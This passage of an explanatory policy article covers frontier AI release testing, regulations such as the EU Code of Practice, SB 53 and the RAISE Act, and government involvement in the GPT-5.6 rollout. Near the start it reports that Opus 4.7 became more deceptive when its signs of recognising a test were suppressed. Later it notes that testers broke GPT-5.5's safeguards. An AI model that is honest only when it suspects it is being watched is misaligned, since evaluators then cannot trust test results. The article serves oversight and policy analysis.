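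According to the review, staff would have liked more time to resolve some open questions, and they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic wrote that it broadly agreed with this list of limitations.

When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was slightly larger than in earlier models. Anthropic called the effect modest but acknowledged that some of the model's honesty might depend on circumstances that resemble a test. That open question affects how far to trust the other results.

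Anthropic has confirmed that it was short of time for this assessment. Readers who call the release rushed also assume that it moved the launch date or cut a planned test, and that more time would have produced a better model. Anthropic has not said that it did either, and nobody has shown that more time would have improved the model.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* concludes that Anthropic had begun to treat warnings about its tests as routine. According to the article, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of doubts about whether the tests still worked, then released Opus 4.7 nine days later despite a more specific warning of the same kind. But Mythos was also the more dangerous model. In a test based on the Firefox browser, it built complete, working attacks in 72.4% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. That difference alone could justify withholding Mythos and releasing Opus 4.7.

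In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz was less surprised by the admission and wrote that the assessment "as always reflects time pressure". Anthropic had made a similar admission about Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Having two in a row makes it less likely that Opus 4.7 was an exception, which is more worrying because it suggests this is how the company normally works.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that the review was limited, because Anthropic had asked whether the chapter matched its internal discussions, not whether the conclusions were correct. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wanted the review repeated with deliberately unreasonable summaries. If Mythos approved of those too, its approval of the real one would mean little.

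### What the rules require

Four sets of rules and commitments now affect how frontier developers test their models or report on them.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outsiders | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
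| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies must hire outside auditors by December 31 | Safety, with standards for internal controls still to come |

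The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most detailed provisions on outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get adequate time and access, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as a guide for most risks and methods. The exception for similar models, which resembles Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos and Opus 4.7, means the next model in a series may get much less outside attention than the first.

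The Code has some legal backing, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They don't have to hire outside testers or wait for approval. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

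Neither state makes outside auditors check whether developers follow their frameworks. In April, Transformer described an Illinois bill that would add such checks.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before the standards are settled. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its procedures may not test the model at all.

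None of these rules sets a minimum for ordinary quality, so a developer can comply with all of them and still release a model that writes worse code than its previous one.

General consumer law gives some people a remedy after a service changes. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive (2019), a consumer can cancel a digital service if the company makes a change that leaves it more than slightly worse to use. The right doesn't apply if the company lets the customer keep the old version at no extra cost. It also doesn't cover business customers, such as the programmers who wanted the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro back.

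### The government's part in releasing GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government went beyond any of these rules when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because the model was comparable in ability to Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

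OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback. An executive order from June 2 had told agencies to design a voluntary system that would give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models, but that system didn't exist yet. OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks during the preview. It also said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

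OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. It had a strong reason to agree, though. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models, and Anthropic had taken them offline. (Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before that happened.)

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on July 9, 13 days after the preview began, once it had received what it called a green light. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that Altman didn't describe the changes. The government's involvement slowed the wider release, but outsiders can't tell how much safer it made the model without knowing what OpenAI changed.

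### Who should decide

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued in April that no frontier developer should make the final decision about its own model. GPT-5.5 could carry out serious cyberattacks, so its safety depended on its safeguards. The best-placed outside testers had broken those safeguards in six hours and couldn't verify the repair. Even if they had found another problem, OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen. Hashim accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but he objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was.

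Developers have a conflict of interest, because they gain from an early launch while other people bear much of the risk. But the GPT-5.5 case most directly supports a smaller reform than giving a government the power to block models. Guaranteeing AISI time with the final version and letting it publish its findings would close the gap in verification. A government veto would still help when a developer knows about a serious danger and wants to launch anyway.

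Outside approval could also be slow. Twenty business days of testing would take four weeks, half the eight-week average between OpenAI's main updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can start before a model is finished, but then someone has to repeat the important tests on the finished model. Delays would also hold back models that help people repair security flaws.

Critics of the GPT-5.6 process worried more about arbitrary power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. A government could use such a system to favour one developer, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

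The people who approve models may have conflicts of interest. OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in the company, though Altman said in July that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". A government that owned such a stake would profit from the launches it was supposed to judge. Independent experts are also hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Transformer reported that Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, was about to become director of CAISI when the Commerce Department changed its mind. The reversal suggests that the institute is not well protected from politics either.

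Regulators can be in a hurry too. American officials want their country's developers to stay ahead of China's, and Altman said he wanted the government's process to be "quick". The evidence on drugs approved just before holidays suggests that moving a decision to a public agency doesn't remove time pressure. An approval system would need published criteria, enough staff, and deadlines that allow for a second round of tests when the first finds a fault.

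### Questions to ask about a release

On launch day, an outsider can usually answer these from the system card and the announcement, or find that the developer left the answer out:

- Did the developer and the outside testers use the version that went on sale?
- Which tests from the previous card are missing, and why?
- Did any result come close to a threshold, or did the threshold change?
- How long did outside testers have, and did they test again after repairs?
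- Which faults did the developer know about, and do its repairs also protect API customers?

After a month, there is more to go on:

- Do independent tests with the same harness confirm the losses?
- Which faults have users found that no published test covered?
- Has the developer corrected the card or changed the model's instructions?
- Have outside evaluators published anything that contradicts the developer?

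The remaining questions need internal records, or testimony from people who were there:

- What launch date did the developer first plan, and why did it change?
- Which planned tests or repairs did the developer drop to meet the date?
- Who warned about the fault before launch, and who overruled them?
- Did the developer have a better checkpoint that it could have released instead?
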